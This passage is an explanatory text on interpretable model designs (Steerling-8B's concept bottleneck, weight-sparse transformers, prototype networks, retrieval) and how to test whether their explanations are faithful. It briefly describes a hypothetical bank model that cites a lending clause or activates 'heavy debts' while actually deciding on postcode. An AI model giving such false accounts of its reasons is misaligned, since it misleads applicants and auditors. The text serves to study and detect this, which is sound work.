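A designer could make the parts of an explanation add up exactly for any model by attaching a list of concepts and defining the remainder as whatever is left over. The explanation is useful only if the remainder is small and the concepts are named accurately. Koh and colleagues' design avoids the remainder by sending everything through the named concepts, but it loses accuracy if the list lacks something the task requires.

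### Concepts that carry more than their names

A concept's score can contain information that its name doesn't cover, which researchers call leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Training can cause leakage because it rewards correct outputs, and the extra information may help the network produce them.

Suppose two applicants each have debts of 45% of their income. The bank's network gives "heavy debts" a score of 0.80 for the applicant in a well-off area and 0.95 for the one in a poor area, so the contributions are −1.6 and −1.9. Both contributions correctly predict the effect of removing the concept, but 0.3 of the second applicant's penalty is due to the postcode. That applicant would see only a larger penalty for debts. An auditor could discover this by changing only the postcode and checking whether the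 "heavy debts" score changes.

To prevent leakage, Koh and colleagues trained the two halves of the model separately. The second half learns from the correct concept labels instead of the first half's scores, so training never rewards the first half for adding extra information to its scores.

### A language model with 33,732 labels

The largest concept bottleneck so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that Guide Labs released in February 2026. Madsen and colleagues describe it in their technical report.

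Guide Labs first needed concept labels for its training text. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, producing about 14 million distinct tags. The researchers grouped similar tags, had a language model name each group, and merged the duplicates. They then added categories for matters such as tone, bringing the total to 33,732 labels. A smaller model applied these labels to a corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens.

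A language model had chosen the names, so the researchers checked whether people found them meaningful. Annotators who saw lists of words typical of a concept found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and called 17% incoherent or noisy. Other annotators rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people averaged 3.50, and names taken from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less. The names therefore seem to describe the labelled text well, at least in this small sample, but the study doesn't show that they also describe what Steerling-8B computes.

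For each token, an ordinary transformer calculates a state h, and the concept module splits it into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the labelled concepts, each a direction multiplied by its activation. The second part, u, is a similar sum over about 100,000 unlabelled concepts that the model forms during training, and ε is the remainder. The score for a possible next word y is then

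ℓ_y = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

where W_y is the list of output weights for that word. To discourage the model from relying on the remainder, training randomly drops part of it. The finished model uses at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts per token, so a person could in principle read the whole list.

Madsen and colleagues report that, in the version trained to follow instructions, concepts account for 89.3% of the output scores, measured by the size of the contributions. This figure combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't show how much of an answer a person could understand. An unlabelled concept's contribution is known exactly, but someone still has to work out what the concept stands for, as with a sparse autoencoder's features.

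The protection against leakage is only temporary. Early in training, Guide Labs replaces the model's concept predictions with the correct labels, much as Koh and colleagues did. It does this less and less often and stops before training ends. The model must then rely on its own predictions, as it will in use, but leakage becomes possible. None of the report's four measures of interpretability directly tests whether a labelled concept carries extra information.

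The split also begins very late in the computation. The concept module contains about 4% of the model's parameters, and most of the rest are in the transformer that produces h. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't make the whole model understandable. If "heavy debts" is active, Steerling-8B can show exactly how much that affected the next word, but not how the transformer computed that activation from the application.

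### Edits the model was trained for

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in words that have been replaced with a special mask token. An auditor who masks a word therefore creates the kind of input the model was trained on, so the change passes the validity test. Guide Labs kept masking parts of users' requests during instruction training so that this would remain true.

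Late in the main training run, the schedule hid most of the text, which lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about a quarter from its peak. A second stage with less masking reversed the drop.

Guide Labs calculates its word scores with integrated gradients, using the mask as the baseline. Madsen and colleagues write that the model was trained on the states along the path from the mask to the real word, but the training they describe uses only the two endpoints, so the points in between are outside its training data. Masking the word completely and running the model again avoids this problem.

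Changing a concept directly also required training. In a late version from the main run, the researchers tried to make the model write about a chosen concept by adding that concept's direction to its activations. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added the direction. After they trained the model on such edits, the average score for expressing the concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25, and the score for writing quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06, both on scales from 0 to 2.

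### Similar text is not a cause

Steerling-8B can also show training text that resembles its output. Guide Labs stored a vector for each of about 11 billion passages. When the model writes, the system finds the nearest vectors and displays their passages. In a test with passages from this index, the search returned the original passage among its top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the search works, but not that the passages it finds influenced the model's output.

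Madsen and colleagues say they are measuring similarity, not influence. A training passage about debt might resemble a refusal letter without having influenced it, and passages about something else might have influenced the letter more. Only retraining, or a good estimate of its results, could show which passages influenced the letter.

A different model produced the search's stored vectors, and a small additional network translates Steerling-8B's states to match them, so the search doesn't measure similarity purely by Steerling-8B's own representations. The results are useful for finding documents to read, for instance to check a fact, but they are weak evidence about why the model wrote what it did.

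### What the concepts cost

Guide Labs compared small models with and without the concept module, using training budgets that varied about a thousandfold, and reports that the module adds a small, fixed overhead. The module takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model whose transformer has 10 million, but its share shrinks as the transformer grows because the list of concepts stays the same length. The interpretability measures generally improved with more compute. For example, the concepts accounted for more of the output, and their directions matched their names better.

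The small models also predicted Steerling-8B's error fairly well, at 2.61 compared with an actual 2.72. Predictions for much larger models are far less certain. The formula includes the lowest error that unlimited scale could reach, and the 90% interval for that error is about 0.14 to 2.47 for models of Steerling-8B's type.

Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged 57.8%. It beat LLaMA 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B but was well behind OLMo 2 7B, which averaged 67.3%. The gap was larger after instruction training, when Steerling-8B scored 33.6% on six benchmarks and five similar models averaged 45.4%. The comparison models are all older and far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

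The benchmarks can't show how much of the gap is due to the concepts, because the models also differ in their training data, compute and design. For instance, Guide Labs found that its main training run included too little mathematics and code. A fairer test would train the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same data without the concept module.

These results come from a company whose business is building interpretable models. Its chief executive, Julius Adebayo, also led the 2018 study that tested heatmaps by scrambling networks. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024) presents models like Steerling-8B as an alternative to reverse engineering, which Adebayo thinks has produced plausible explanations but not systems that people can reliably steer.

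Outside assessments are scarce. *Steerling-8B: The First Inherently Interpretable Language Model*, a short post on the forum site GreaterWrong, objects that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. As stated, the objection is too strong, because the concept contributions are part of the sum that produces each word. But the transformer might in effect compute an answer first and then activate whichever concepts lead to it. The bank's model could base a refusal on the postcode and activate "heavy debts" to produce it. The contributions would still add up exactly, so detecting the problem would require a test that varied the postcode and the debts separately.

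### Removing most of the connections

Researchers at OpenAI have tried to make the transformer itself readable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with few connections is less able to take part in many unrelated calculations.

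One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The model does this in two steps:

1. An early layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

2. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where its sign determines which mark the model writes.

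The whole circuit has 12 nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and nine connections. Across 20 simple tasks, circuits in the sparse models were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuits could still perform the tasks when every other node was held at its average activation, and removing them from the full model made it perform much worse.

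The researchers used another circuit to predict a mistake. To decide how many brackets should close a list, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. A long list should dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the researchers used it to predict errors on inputs they hadn't used to find the circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

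Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. Explaining even a simple circuit took a researcher about a day. They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model switched marks, but a similar edit for another task had a weaker effect.

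A sparse model's circuits can still be misleading. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on English sentences and also found that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. In one task, the model had to continue "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him", to match the first name. To find circuits, Drori used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it almost none because they relied on this shortcut, which the model wasn't using.

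The search even found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed a nonsense rule, writing "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, with over 95% accuracy. Drori attributes this to the search rather than the sparse training. Drori also set the activations of nodes outside the circuit to zero, where Gao and colleagues had used averages, and thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits. Sparse networks are easier to read, but researchers still have to check that the circuit they find works the way the whole network does.

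### Answering from stored cases

Some networks store examples and use them to make predictions, as nearest-neighbour methods and support vector machines do. Rudin describes an image classifier by Chen, Li and colleagues that stores parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It compares a new image with these prototypes and scores each species by a weighted sum of the similarities. The matches it displays are the ones it used to compute the scores, and it was about as accurate as the ordinary network it came from.

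A deep network still calculates the similarities, so a match between two birds' heads doesn't reveal whether the colour, the shape or the background made them similar. The stored picture also doesn't fully explain how training led to the answer. Without that picture, the network might have stored another sparrow and given the same answer, and the other training images helped determine how it measures similarity.

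Madsen and colleagues mention PRISM, a language model that works on the same principle. It forms each prediction from a few learned prototypes, each linked to a group of similar training examples. These links are part of the model's design, whereas Steerling-8B searches for similar text after writing its answer. But PRISM is much smaller than Steerling-8B.

### Answering from retrieved documents

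Other systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds document passages relevant to a user's question and adds them to the language model's prompt. Suppose the bank's system retrieves this clause from its lending policy: "Refuse applicants whose debts exceed 40% of income, because borrowers above this level often miss payments." The model then refuses an applicant whose debts are 45% of income and cites the clause.

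If the bank saves the prompt, it has a record of everything the model read. The clause also contains a justification, which none of the other designs provides. XPLAIN used its recorded principles to write each step, but a language model may cite the policy and still base its decision on the postcode or on habits it learned in training, so its citation, like other written accounts, may be false.

The bank can test this by changing the clause to 50% and running the model again. If the model now approves the applicant, the clause affected the decision. If it still refuses, the cited clause was not the only reason, and may not have been a reason at all. The test is likely to be valid because the edited clause is realistic text. To test an old decision, the bank also needs the version of the policy that applied then.

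### Which reasons each design keeps

| Design | Input evidence | Mechanism | Training cause | Justification | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short rule list | Yes | Yes | No | No | Expert work, and meaningful inputs |
| Steerling-8B | By masking words | Last step only | No, only similar text | No | Labelling the corpus, and probably some performance |
| Weight-sparse transformer | By tracing or testing | For simple tasks | No | No | 100–1,000 times the compute |
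| Prototype network | The parts that matched | Last step only | In part | No | More difficult training |
| Retrieved documents | Candidates to test | No | No | If the documents state it | Search, and an archive of old versions |

Most rows lack a training cause because these designs restrict the kind of model that training can produce but don't record how training produced it. As with a decision tree, nobody can trace a rule to particular training cases unless someone kept the data. With the data, though, a rule list is quick to investigate, because a person can remove some of the cases and rerun CORELS, which finds the best list again in about a minute.
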